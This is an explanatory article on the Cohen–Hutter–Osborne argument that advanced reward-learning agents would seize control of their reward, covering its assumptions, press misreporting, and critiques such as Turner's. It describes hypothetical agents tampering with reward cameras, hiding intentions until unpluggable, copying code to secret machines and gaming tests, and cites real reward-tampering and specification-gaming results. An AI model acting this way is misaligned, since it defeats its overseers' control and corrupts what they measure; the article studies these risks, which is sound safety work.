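# Reception and criticism of the Cohen–Hutter–Osborne argument that advanced AI would seize control of its reward

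## The argument and its six assumptions

The Cohen–Hutter–Osborne argument is a claim in AI safety about what a very capable artificial agent would do if it learned its goal from a reward. Michael K. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Maike Osborne published it in AI Magazine in August 2022 as "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward". They concluded that, under six assumptions, such an agent would take control of its reward and would probably kill everyone in the course of keeping that control. They ran no experiment, and nobody has built such an agent. Anyone who rejects one of the assumptions can reject the conclusion.

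Cohen was a doctoral student at Oxford when the article came out. His profile on the site of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, now lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at UC Berkeley. Hutter's homepage lists positions at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and describes his long work on "universal artificial intelligence", a mathematical theory of rational agents. Osborne, who supervised Cohen, is professor of machine learning at Oxford. Osborne's college, Exeter, also notes the 2013 study in which Osborne and the economist Carl Frey estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation.

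### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training or running an agent, here a program that chooses actions, by giving it numerical rewards that depend on what it does. Nobody tells the program how its actions lead to reward, so it has to work that out as it goes. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients so as to cure the most. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cure is the reward. The results from early patients also help show which treatment works, so part of the problem is finding out where reward comes from, and the argument starts from that part.

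Programs that beat people at Go, often cited as successes of RL, are a poor guide to the agents in this argument. A Go program starts with the rules, which give it a nearly complete model of its world. Nobody can write out the rules of the real world, so an agent acting there must learn its model from experience.

The reward is also only an indicator of something else, the behaviour it is meant to encourage. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Osborne told MPs about a dog in Paris in 1908 that pulled a child out of the Seine and was given a piece of steak. The dog went on to rescue children suspiciously often, and an investigation found that it was pushing them in. Researchers call this specification gaming. The dog found an unintended solution to the task but did not interfere with the supply of steak. Cohen gave the same committee the example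 of a dog trained with treats that finds the treat cupboard. Once it can open the cupboard, it no longer needs to do the task. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne call this intervening in the provision of reward, which means acting on the physical process that delivers the reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### The box and the camera

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" uses a main example that rules out errors in measuring what is good, to isolate the problem of an agent seizing control of its reward. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions make the number go up, and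 take them.

Every reward in the agent's history so far has equalled both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so two hypotheses fit the record equally well. The first, here called the intended-goal model, is that reward follows the number on the box, and so the state of the world, which is what the designers care about. The second, here called the reward-signal model, is that reward follows whatever number reaches the camera, however it got there. In a podcast interview released in June 2023, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these models "distal" and "proximal", for far from and near to the agent's computation. He adds that there are other models similar to the second, such as one in which reward follows the number that travels down the wire from the software.

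Ordinary experience cannot separate the two models, because the two numbers are always the same when the camera has a clear view of the box. The agent can separate them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The software then reads the number on the paper, and the reward equals that number, so the statement "past rewards match the box" becomes false. The experiment could not have come out the other way, because the wiring runs through the camera. Cohen grants that both models would have stayed equally correct if the agent had never interfered.

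As a remedy, Cohen's interviewers proposed showing the agent some sheets of paper during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replied that the marking needs its own signal, such as a button, and that a slightly longer reward-signal model then fits everything again. In that model, reward is what the camera sees as long as nobody presses the button. He thought that adding such complications might eventually make the model too elaborate for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to look into it.

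The argument also applies to systems other than boxes. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news item on the work, describes an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a human smile, and that glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. In the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Cohen*, Cohen states the point generally, for any physical system that exists to give the agent observations about its goal.

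### What the test is worth

An invented example shows why an agent that plans well would use the paper. Suppose the box keeps showing 0.6, the paper has a 1 on it, the agent gives each model a probability of one half, and 1,000 steps remain.

If the intended-goal model is true, covering the camera doesn't change the reward, and the agent only loses time. If it loses a full step's reward this way, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the reward-signal model is true, the paper over the camera adds 0.4 to the reward at every step while it stays up, so the expected gain over 1,000 steps is about 0.5 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 200.

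The result depends little on the probability being one half. On these figures, an agent with 1,000 steps to go gains from the test whenever the reward-signal model has a probability above about 0.15%. With five steps to go, the probability would have to be above about 23%. So it matters a great deal how far ahead the agent plans, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave this way.

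The expected gain of 200 also depends on the paper staying in place. If people took it down after one step and made sure it never went back up, the expected gain would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, less than the agent would lose by running the test. If they switched the agent off, it would lose the about 600 it could have had by leaving the camera alone. An agent that can't keep control of the camera therefore has little reason to tamper with it, at least where people can see.

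### The six assumptions

Later in 2022, Cohen restated the assumptions one by one in an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (Cohen, 2022), and estimated the probability that each would fail. The assumptions are given below in plain words.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. This brings the reward-signal model into play at all: people can think of it, so the agent will too. Cohen's illustration is an agent that meets one new video game after another and plays each 50 times. To do well it must spend the first few rounds guessing what earns points and checking the guess.

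2. Such an agent is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning something, and to act rationally on that understanding. This supports the decision to run the test when the sums favour it. Cohen does not regard the assumption as a formality, since he has himself designed an agent that violates it.

3. The agent is not likely to have a large inductive bias against the reward-signal model. An inductive bias is a preference among hypotheses that a learner has before the evidence comes in. A strong enough one would push the probability of the reward-signal model so low that testing it would be a waste of time. The agent need not favour the model; it only has to keep it as a live possibility.

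4. Experiments that tell the two models apart are possible, and cost little according to either model. This supports the test itself. Cohen argues that calling the test expensive amounts to saying that no cheap version exists anywhere in a vast range of options, and he doubts that human operators could close them all off.

5. If nobody can conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules an achievement out, then it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions. This supports the step from a brief experiment to lasting control of the reward.

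6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a weaker player in a game, if winning is possible. This supports the last step, in which people try to stop the agent and fail.

The third assumption depends most clearly on the agent's circumstances, and Cohen says it would fail for some agents. A program that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards with "reward comes from winning". To predict the same rewards, the rival explanation must include a planet, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result. But if an agent's work requires it to understand computers and cameras, the reward-signal model adds very little to what the agent must already represent.

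The first assumption leaves open whether an agent that forms a hypothesis about reward will also choose actions for the sake of reward, and the argument needs it to do both. Cohen thinks it will if it is competent enough, on the ground that no agent could collect reward far better than a person in every kind of setting without trying to. His critics deny that training on reward produces agents that seek it.

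### From a secure reward to a contest for energy

Suppose the agent has run its test and now plans for the number the camera sees, which cannot go above 1. Once the paper showing a 1 is in place, the agent can only improve the probability that the camera will keep seeing it, and that probability never reaches certainty. In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter include asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera, and they argue that more energy can always reduce the risk a little.

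Cohen's interviewer on Hear This Idea suspected that at some point the trouble of making the reward more secure would outweigh the benefit. Cohen replied that the agent would build a defence against comets if doing so raised the probability of full reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. People would call that a waste because they count spent energy as a loss, but the agent picks actions by expected reward alone. Cohen said it is unclear how anyone would build our sense of waste into it.

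People need some of the same energy, for instance to grow food. Futurism's *We're Doomed* quotes Cohen as saying that with finite resources "there's unavoidable competition", and that one should not expect to win it against something "capable of outfoxing you at every turn". People are also the most likely to take the paper down. None of this requires ill will from the agent. Cohen compared the situation, before the committee, to training a bear in the woods with a bag of treats. The method works on a dog, but the bear is strong enough to take the bag.

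Cohen's interviewer pressed him on why the agent would not just change a line of its own code, set the reward in memory to its maximum and leave the world alone. Cohen answered that the agent might well make that edit, but it would have to secure the computer too. Otherwise someone would notice that the machine had stopped working and shut it down, perhaps the next day, and an agent that plans over a long period would foresee this.

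The other host wondered whether the difference between the two models matters, since an agent that held the intended-goal model might also seize power to keep anyone from interfering. Cohen conceded that it might. But the box by definition tracks how good the world is, so whatever that agent did to raise the number would be good. If a person typed in how satisfied she was instead, an agent with the intended-goal model would have a reason not to seize power, since a takeover would probably leave her dissatisfied. An agent with the reward-signal model would have no such reason, because it could enter the number itself.

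### Which agents the argument covers

Cohen's essay defines a "sufficiently advanced" agent as one that could take over the world if it wanted to. He says he does not expect human-level AI to pose an existential risk, except by helping to create something more capable. His definition makes the sixth assumption nearly true by stipulation. Cohen more or less says so himself, writing that the assumption amounts to the claim that "dangerous AI", as he uses the term, is a coherent idea. The remaining uncertainty is whether anyone will build an agent this capable and whether it will meet the other conditions.

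Cohen told the Center for AI Policy's podcast in October 2024 that the 2022 argument covers a category of agents and does not predict which agents people are likely to build. The category excludes programs that only predict and programs that imitate people, since a good imitation would be no more inclined to take over the world than the person it copies. He called the language models of 2024 an "unholy hybrid", technically reinforcement learners but strong mainly because they imitate human text. He was more pointed by March 2026. In the abstract of a talk, Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, he said he would discuss how AI companies "may be heading toward" the problem, and that the known ways of avoiding it appear to make a system less capable. Much of the press coverage in 2022 had left out the argument's conditions and reported the catastrophe as a forecast.

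## What the press reported and how the authors qualified it

Much of the 2022 coverage was based on one sentence. On 6 September, in the third of fifteen posts on Twitter, Cohen wrote that "under the conditions we have identified" the authors' conclusion was much stronger than that of any earlier publication, and that an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely". This claim assumes that somebody runs an agent that meets the six assumptions. An estimate of the overall likelihood of catastrophe would also need the probability that somebody will run one.

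The two claims can involve very different probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the conditions have a 20% chance of holding, and that catastrophe has a 90% chance if they do. The probability of catastrophe by this route is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%, which few people would call likely.

### The headlines of September 2022

Motherboard, Vice's technology section, headlined its story "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity", according to Vice's follow-up, *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. The headline omitted both the argument's conditions and the word "likely". Tangermann's Futurism article, *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, kept "likely" but not the conditions.

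BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy Mankind* (2022) introduced the word "soon". Cohen's sentence gives no date, and BGR's own first paragraph uses "one day".

Cohen used the word "unavoidable" in his thread to describe the competition for energy between people and a much more advanced agent, once such an agent exists. The Independent applied it to the catastrophe itself in the headline *'Existential catastrophe' caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*. Tangermann made a similar mistake in telling readers that, according to the researchers, there was not much anyone could do.

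Cohen and Hutter had ended their article for The Conversation with suggestions for avoiding the catastrophe. They asked technical researchers to design agents that might violate the argument's assumptions. They also raised the possibility of banning agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people. They thought so few groups were trying to build very advanced reinforcement learners that it might be possible to persuade them to do something safer.

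BGR, Futurism and The Independent all printed Cohen's sentence in full below the headline, including its reference to conditions, but none of them explained what those conditions were. Cohen had remarked that AIs intervening in the provision of their rewards would have very bad consequences. BGR presented this as the "chief" assumption, but it is part of the conclusion.

Das (2022) had a shorter, milder headline, *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*. It also left out the paper's conditions, but a claim that AI "might" destroy mankind hardly needs them. The article itself then opened with a "high probability" that AI would wipe out humanity, a stronger claim that needed the conditions and again lacked them.

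The alarm also came from Cohen and Hutter themselves, who wrote in The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They admitted that the argument may start to feel like a lot of assumptions, but told readers to "note how plausible each is". In his prize essay on existential risk (X-risk), *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen called the 2022 article "the only peer-reviewed argument that AI X-risk is likely". Like Tangermann's headline, this description leaves out the argument's conditions.

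Cohen also seems to believe something close to the unconditional claim. Asked on Hear This Idea in June 2023 how the theory bears on what will really happen, he said that the argument moves the uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, and that he thought this was "in practice a likely outcome". He was deliberately optimistic in reaching the essay's estimate of at least 39%. So the headlines misreported the published argument, but apart from "soon" and "unavoidable" they were not far from what its first author expected.

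### DeepMind's objection

DeepMind asked Motherboard to remove its name from the story. A spokesperson said that DeepMind "was not involved in this work", that Hutter had contributed only as a university professor, that the journal had listed the DeepMind affiliation in error, and that the authors had requested corrections. DeepMind would not say whether it agreed with the article's conclusions, so its denial of involvement has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

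Cohen asked for a similar correction. Vice kept the headline, saying its policy is to change headlines only to fix factual errors. Vice was right on the narrow point that Hutter was a DeepMind researcher, as the headline said. The first line of his website gave DeepMind as his employer, and the article still listed the company when Vice wrote its follow-up.

DeepMind had a better case against the headlines about "Google and Oxford scientists", which suggest that Google was involved in the work. The Independent made a worse error by attributing the warning to a "DeepMind researcher" in its headline, although the only one of the three authors it quotes by name is Cohen, who was at Oxford. Below the headline, it credits the advice to progress "slowly – if at all" to the paper, and a few paragraphs later to Cohen.

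Vice compared the episode with the case of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google. Vice reported that in 2020 Google demanded she retract a paper on ethical problems in large machine learning models and take her name off it, and ultimately fired her. Gebru said that when she asked whether she could sign the paper with an affiliation other than Google, people laughed.

The comparison works on the question of affiliation. In 2020 Google would not let a researcher separate her work from her employer, and in 2022 DeepMind insisted on the separation. But Vice reported no attempt to make Hutter withdraw the article and no penalty for writing it, and his homepage still lists his position at DeepMind. On the evidence Vice gives, the company wanted to distance itself from the paper, which falls short of suppressing it.

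### A sceptical reply

Denyse O'Leary dismissed the argument in Mind Matters' *Oh, Not This Again*. She worked from second-hand reports, including a passage that matches BGR's story. She objected that the scenario assumes an algorithm could "want" anything apart from human engineering, and that nobody has explained how a program doing calculations becomes a being with needs, hostilities and ambitions.

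This mostly misses the argument, in which the agent does what people engineered it to do and need not be hostile. O'Leary comes close to a serious question, whether training with reward produces a system that pursues reward, but she does not explore it or name any assumption that she thinks would fail.

Most of O'Leary's article is about other things: self-checkout tills, the retouching of old films, and surveillance through household robots. In a 2024 interview for the Center for AI Policy, Cohen complained about academics who say they are more concerned about one problem than another, and give reasons to worry about the first but no reason not to worry about the second. His complaint is fair against O'Leary, but it wouldn't be against someone who had to choose where to spend limited time or money, because that person does need to compare problems.

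### "Kill everyone"

The phrase "kill everyone" dates from a second round of coverage, more than four months later. On 25 January 2023 Cohen and Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was opening an inquiry into the governance of AI. Cohen told the MPs he would rather discuss "superhuman" AI than "transformative" AI. He defined superhuman AI as AI that does pretty much any task better than people can.

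Tracey Crouch, one of the MPs, then asked what risks AI systems pose to their users and to people who encounter them in everyday life, and how to mitigate those risks. Cohen answered that superhuman AI brings a risk of a different class, "which is that it could kill everyone". He explained it with the dog that finds the treat cupboard and the bear that takes the bag.

Crouch said Cohen had implied that the risk could not be mitigated. "No, it can," Cohen replied. He made an exception for programs that only predict or imitate people. He added that AI was "the wrong concept" for regulators, who should target "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world".

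Two other MPs objected. Stephen Metcalfe thought people could simply pull the plug. Cohen agreed that today they could, but said that something much smarter than people would avoid raising suspicion while people could still unplug it, and might first copy its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called this unrealistic and changed the subject.

Aaron Bell compared the worry to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN would end the universe. Cohen replied that academics had stopped worrying about the accelerator after looking more closely, but still found AI concerning after doing the same. His reply made academic opinion sound more settled than it was, and in the 2024 interview he called academics "very divided".

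Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said. He called the bleak scenario "realistic", arguing that AI is an attempt to bottle what makes humans special, and that humans had been a danger to other species, such as the dodo. He also warned of an arms race between the US and China and among technology firms. He was more tentative about the comparison with nuclear weapons than the reports suggest. If everyone came to see advanced AI as a comparable danger, he said, "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks for governing it".

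### How the papers reported the hearing

The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* dropped that "if" and stated flatly that AI is as great a danger as nuclear weapons. It also attributed to Osborne a remark Cohen made about AI outfoxing people geopolitically. The Week's *Call for regulation to stop AI ‘eliminating the whole human race’* contains the same flat statement. It also presents the arms race as Osborne's reason for calling the bleak scenario realistic, although Osborne brought it up in answer to a later question.

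TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023) attributed Osborne's words about the arms race to Cohen. It also set Cohen's 2022 tweet beside his evidence to the MPs, which is probably why some readers thought the phrase came from the paper. The article quoted him as warning that humanity should "only carefully and slowly progress its AI technologies", but those are Tangermann's own words from a 2022 Futurism article, where they are not a quotation. *Professor Maike Osborne speaks on the governance of AI* (Mumby, 2023), published by Osborne's own college, wrongly credited her with the treat cupboard analogy.

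Mixing up the two witnesses' names does little harm to the argument, especially since they agreed. Tangermann, in *Oxford Scientists Warn AI Could Be More Deadly Than Nuclear Weapons*, changed the argument itself. He wrote that superhuman AI could kill everyone "in the wrong hands", but in Cohen's argument the agent escapes its operators, whoever they are. He also wrote that Cohen argued people need to be able to pull the plug on such a system, when Cohen's point was that by then they might not be able to.

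Tangermann also reported that Cohen and Osborne had predicted AI more capable than humans "as soon as the end of the century". Osborne had said it might come "even this century" but was not an immediate prospect. Cohen had said he had no idea when it would come. Pressed for a guess, he gave a small chance of something like it within five years and some chance that it would take more than 60.

Not every outlet emphasized extinction. Computer Weekly's *MPs warned of AI arms race to the bottom* reported Osborne's warning about firms cutting corners but left out the phrase "kill everyone". *Oxford researchers warn about the dangers of AI*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, opened with that phrase but reported that both witnesses were reluctant to give timetables.

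### Which agents, and when

The most important qualification is that the agent must be able to take over the world. In his essay, Cohen explains that a takeover would require the agent to withstand attempts to shut it off, and that if people could not destroy it even with conventional weapons, it would have to control strategically important infrastructure. He told Hear This Idea that he doubted the argument would hold for less capable agents, because people would switch them off as soon as they did anything that looked bad.

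He sets no limit on how long it might take to get from human-level AI to an agent of that kind. The argument doesn't need a sudden jump, and his estimate assumes that human-level AI will come at least a year before such an agent. In June 2023 he thought it plausible, though not particularly likely, that sufficiently advanced agents were another 80 years away. He still told the MPs to prepare for the early end of the range, since being caught unprepared would be much worse than preparing too early.

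The other qualification is that the argument may not apply to an agent that violates one of its assumptions. Cohen's biography at LawZero describes his research as mostly a search for designs for such agents, "with some success". One of his designs, which he calls Boxed Myopic AI, puts the agent and a human operator in a sealed room. The agent cares only about the reward it gets during the current session. When the operator presses the button to leave, the session ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its words could change the world outside, but by the time they do, it can no longer gain any reward it cares about.

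Such an agent is less useful because everything it produces has to go through the person in the room. Cohen grants that it could not deal with the economy at high speed. His interviewer at the Center for AI Policy added that businesses would by default prefer agents without the constraint. That seems right, and it is a reason to doubt that businesses will adopt a safe design merely because it exists.

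### From reward to long-term planning

In April 2024 Cohen took the argument into policy with four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known computer scientists in AI. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in Science, extended the concern from RL agents to "long-term planning agents", whose goals need not come from reward. Cohen defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period.

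So the target became wider, although the proposed ban applies only above some level of capability. Under the proposal, developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The case for a ban is that a capable agent is hard to test both safely and reliably. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape is dangerous because the agent might escape. Researchers could offer a fake chance instead, but an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until it is over. Cohen said in the 2024 interview that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that fake chances work on the best agents of the day, and that all of this would be irrelevant to the first agent that recognised the deception.

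He acknowledged that the ban would also catch harmless systems. Some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", he said, but nobody knows how to build those or tell them apart from the dangerous ones. He suggested using the amount of computation in training as a rough proxy for capability, with a limit somewhere between 10 to the "20 something" and 10 to the "30 something" operations. A law would need a specific limit, and that range covers many orders of magnitude.

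The 2022 argument did not include a forecast of which agents people would build. Within months of that interview, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues addressed the question in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They wrote that the leading AI companies are increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act on their own across almost all the tasks people can do. Cohen continued in the same direction in a March 2026 talk. However, a generalist agent that plans does not necessarily plan for the sake of reward, and the critics who took the 2022 argument most seriously focused on that point.

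## Whether a trained agent would pursue reward at all

The agent in the Cohen–Hutter–Osborne argument chooses its actions because it expects them to bring reward. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner doubts that training with reward normally produces such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward to the completed task when it can have only one. For example, a reward-optimizing robot trained to put away trash would rather have someone press its reward button than see the trash in the can.

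### What reward does in training

Turner's objection starts from policy-gradient training. A policy is the part of the system, usually a neural network, that turns a situation into probabilities for the possible actions. The system tries an action, a reward comes in, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with high reward become more probable in similar situations. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the adjustment is

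learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability the network gave to the action, and the gradient is the direction of change in the network's internal numbers that raises that probability fastest.

Suppose a robot puts trash in the can 20% of the time, and a single internal number θ sets this probability as 1/(1 + e^−θ). θ starts at about −1.39. After one success, with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 1, the algorithm raises θ by 0.8, which raises the probability to about 36%. With a reward of 0, θ doesn't change. The reward only sets the size of the adjustment, so the robot doesn't have to observe the reward, predict it or know that it exists.

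Turner gives the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward would strengthen that thought too, and Turner accepts that people can come to care about reward in this way. But he saw no reason to expect such thoughts at the start. Likewise, nobody expects a robot trained in a room with blue walls to end up pursuing blue walls.

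People often argue that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should select the ones that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but did not produce people who make fitness their goal. If a robot gets reward exactly when trash goes into the can, training equally favours a robot that wants trash in the can and one that wants reward.

The robot may become clever enough to understand the button. It could then predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and to stop putting trash away. If it cares about putting trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks people usually avoid directly stimulating their own reward for the same reason. He and Pope developed this into shard theory, the view that RL builds many context-dependent motivations rather than a single drive for reward.

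In a footnote, Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This case is awkward because the choice is close to the one that defines a reward optimizer, although Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal. He expects intelligent RL agents to care about reward a little, but not as their main motive.

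### Cohen's video games

Cohen replied in his prize essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He grants that a program could become superhuman at chess by trying to win, with no interest in reward. But he argues that an agent faced with a series of new video games needs the rewards to learn what counts as success.

When Cohen put this case to his critics on Twitter, they said the agent could, like people, start with expectations about success and revise them for the game it is playing. Cohen answered that if reward measures success, then finding out what causes success and doing it is the same as deliberately optimizing reward. He added that an agent that had found this strategy in games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would discover that it works there too. The critics had not responded, and Cohen wanted readers to conclude "that's that then".

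The game examples show that a capable agent must learn from reward, but not that it must want a high reward regardless of how it comes about. Suppose a game gives points for losing lives. A player with a fixed idea of success would do badly, so Cohen is right that a good player uses the score to correct its idea of success. But a person can accept a strange scoring rule and still think that editing the score file is cheating. A commenter on Cohen's essay similarly argued that a player who doesn't want points from cheating behaves like a reward maximiser only if "reward" means the points the player would have got without cheating.

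Turner partly supports Cohen's generalization from games to everything else. He wrote that if an agent's training is broad, every task may strengthen thoughts about reward, while only mazes strengthen an interest in mazes and only sonnets strengthen an interest in sonnets. He added that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

### The monk and Assumption 1

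Another objection in the comments used the example of a monk who predicts that a narcotic would feel more rewarding than any meditation, but refuses it because he also predicts that taking it would shift his goals towards the drug. The monk has formed a good hypothesis about reward, as Cohen's first assumption requires of an advanced agent, yet he does not seek reward.

Cohen answered that under the assumption an agent "will do" this kind of hypothesising, whereas the objector had read it as a claim about what an agent can do. He added that the environment the agent hypothesises about includes the source of its reward, and he regretted not making it clearer that the assumption entails an agent that deliberately models the origin of reward. The objector replied that the monk does that too. The objector is right on this point, because even the clarified assumption doesn't give the agent a motive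 to pursue reward.

Cohen also answered that the deeper motive doesn't matter. If Edward Snowden tried to enter the White House, one could predict his arrest without knowing why he went. Likewise, an agent that pursues reward for some further purpose is still pursuing reward. This is a fair reply about a player who chases points because he is competitive, at least while points serve his purpose, but it doesn't apply to the monk, who isn't chasing the drug for any purpose.

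### Are people reinforcement learners?

Cohen thinks the critics who appeal to shard theory are wrong about where human goals come from. As he reads it, the theory assumes that the human brain starts out random and gets all its goals from reinforcement learning. If that were true, the fact that people don't spend their lives maximising dopamine would be evidence about RL agents. Cohen thinks the assumption is plainly false, because people have innate desires. He points out that many people remember being attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically, so past rewards can't have taught them the attraction. If evolution wrote many of our goals into the brain directly, that would explain why we don't pursue reward at all costs.

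A commenter called this a misunderstanding. Shard theory also assumes that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input, and that the genome hard-codes the circuits that deliver reward. Those circuits are at least part of what Cohen would call innate. Pope said on the podcast AXRP that most of human cognition comes from prediction, with "a little bit of RL on top". He also said that the genome specifies some behaviour directly but puts little information about behaviour into the structure of the cortex.

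Cohen misdescribed the theory, but part of his complaint is right. Learning to predict the world doesn't by itself give anyone a goal, and the more goals the genome supplies, the less we can infer from people about a machine that has only reward to learn from. That weakens Turner's comparison with people who refuse drugs. It doesn't affect his point about policy gradients, which doesn't depend on any comparison with people, so Cohen was wrong to suggest that the whole dispute rests on a mistake about the brain.

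### Planners, buttons and Bengio

In September 2023 Turner clarified in a note added to his essay that it addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which train a system without giving it a model of the world to plan with. He later explained that he had analysed only this case but thinks the lesson applies more widely. He makes an exception for systems that get most of their power from explicitly searching for reward. The purest example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" (stimulate its own reward directly) unless its reward is something like a constant. He doesn't think this matters in practice, because he knows of no real training method that produces something like AIXI in the limit.

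The agent in the 2022 argument is a model-based planner. It predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one it expects to bring the most reward. Turner does not dispute that such a planner optimizes reward, but he and Cohen disagree about whether training will produce one.

The two sides are closer still on whether an AI would take control of the button. Turner's essay quotes Pope as saying that an AI "would probably want to establish control over the button", so that nobody could use it to change the AI's values. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. People would lose control of the button either way, but the consequences could be quite different. An agent that only wants to protect its values has no need to keep a reward at its maximum for a million years, or to take energy from people for that purpose. How dangerous such an agent is depends on its values.

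A reply to Turner on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, agrees that RL doesn't by default produce systems with reward as their goal, but argues that they may wirehead anyway. The training algorithm searches possible policies, one of which sets a certain location in the computer's memory to a large number. The algorithm will strengthen that policy if it finds it, because no honest policy gets as much reward. The policy may be aimed at the memory location without any notion of "reward". Similarly, people can become addicted to drugs without ever setting out to maximise reward.

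Turner's essay has a partial answer. The theorems that guarantee an RL algorithm will find the best policy require it to explore far more than any real agent could, since an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. To prevent the agent from stumbling on the button early in training, he recommends keeping the button away from it until it can understand what pressing it would do. The advice is sensible, but it makes safety depend on what the agent encounters in training, which is hard to guarantee for a system that trains on thousands of different computer tasks.

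Turner also objected to how Yoshua Bengio used the 2022 article. By Turner's account, Bengio claimed in a talk at an alignment workshop that trained policies will by default maximise reward outside the situations they trained in, and cited the article on the next slide. When Turner challenged him there, Bengio disagreed, but later seemed to Turner to soften the claim. A commenter suggested that Bengio had meant only that training searches for a policy with maximum reward, which Turner would not dispute.

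Bengio and colleagues published an argument in 2025 that does not rest on the definition of RL, whatever Bengio meant in the talk. They suggest that an AI with no chance to tamper during training might later reinterpret its past rewards as the output of a physical mechanism, and behave very differently once it could control that mechanism. Like Cohen, they compare the AI to a bear strong enough to take its treats, which in their version are fish. But a bear wants fish before anyone trains it. An untrained network has no desires, so the comparison assumes that training gives it a desire for reward, which Turner says need not happen.

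### Gaming the task and tampering with the reward

There is now a good deal of evidence that RL makes language models game their tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four models with their pre-RL versions. In all four pairs, the RL-trained model exploited flaws in its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The RL-trained models also remarked on such flaws more often, for example that they could score highly on a data-entry exercise without knowing what the task was.

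Turner does not count this against his essay, because a model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass its tests has found an unintended solution without tampering with the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction because better-specified rewards can reduce ordinary gaming, but only a design that keeps the reward out of the agent's control can prevent wireheading.

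The distinction can be hard to make. In the discussion of Turner's view, a commenter described a model that was supposed to speed up a program but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward, like a camera. On that reading, the model acted much like an agent that puts a sheet of paper in front of the camera.

On direct tampering, Turner relies on Anthropic's 2024 experiment "Sycophancy to Subterfuge". The researchers trained Claude models on a series of tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave them an opportunity to rewrite their own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials, or roughly 0.02%, which he takes as support for his view. Bengio and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that leading AI systems are capable of weak forms of reward tampering.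 Both readings are fair, because such a low rate shows that tampering can happen and also that these models had no strong drive towards it. The models are now more than two years old, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Turner's reassessment

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started pursuing it early in training, before it had a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before RL begins, so thoughts about reward may be present from the start, and RL can strengthen them in the way the 2022 essay describes.

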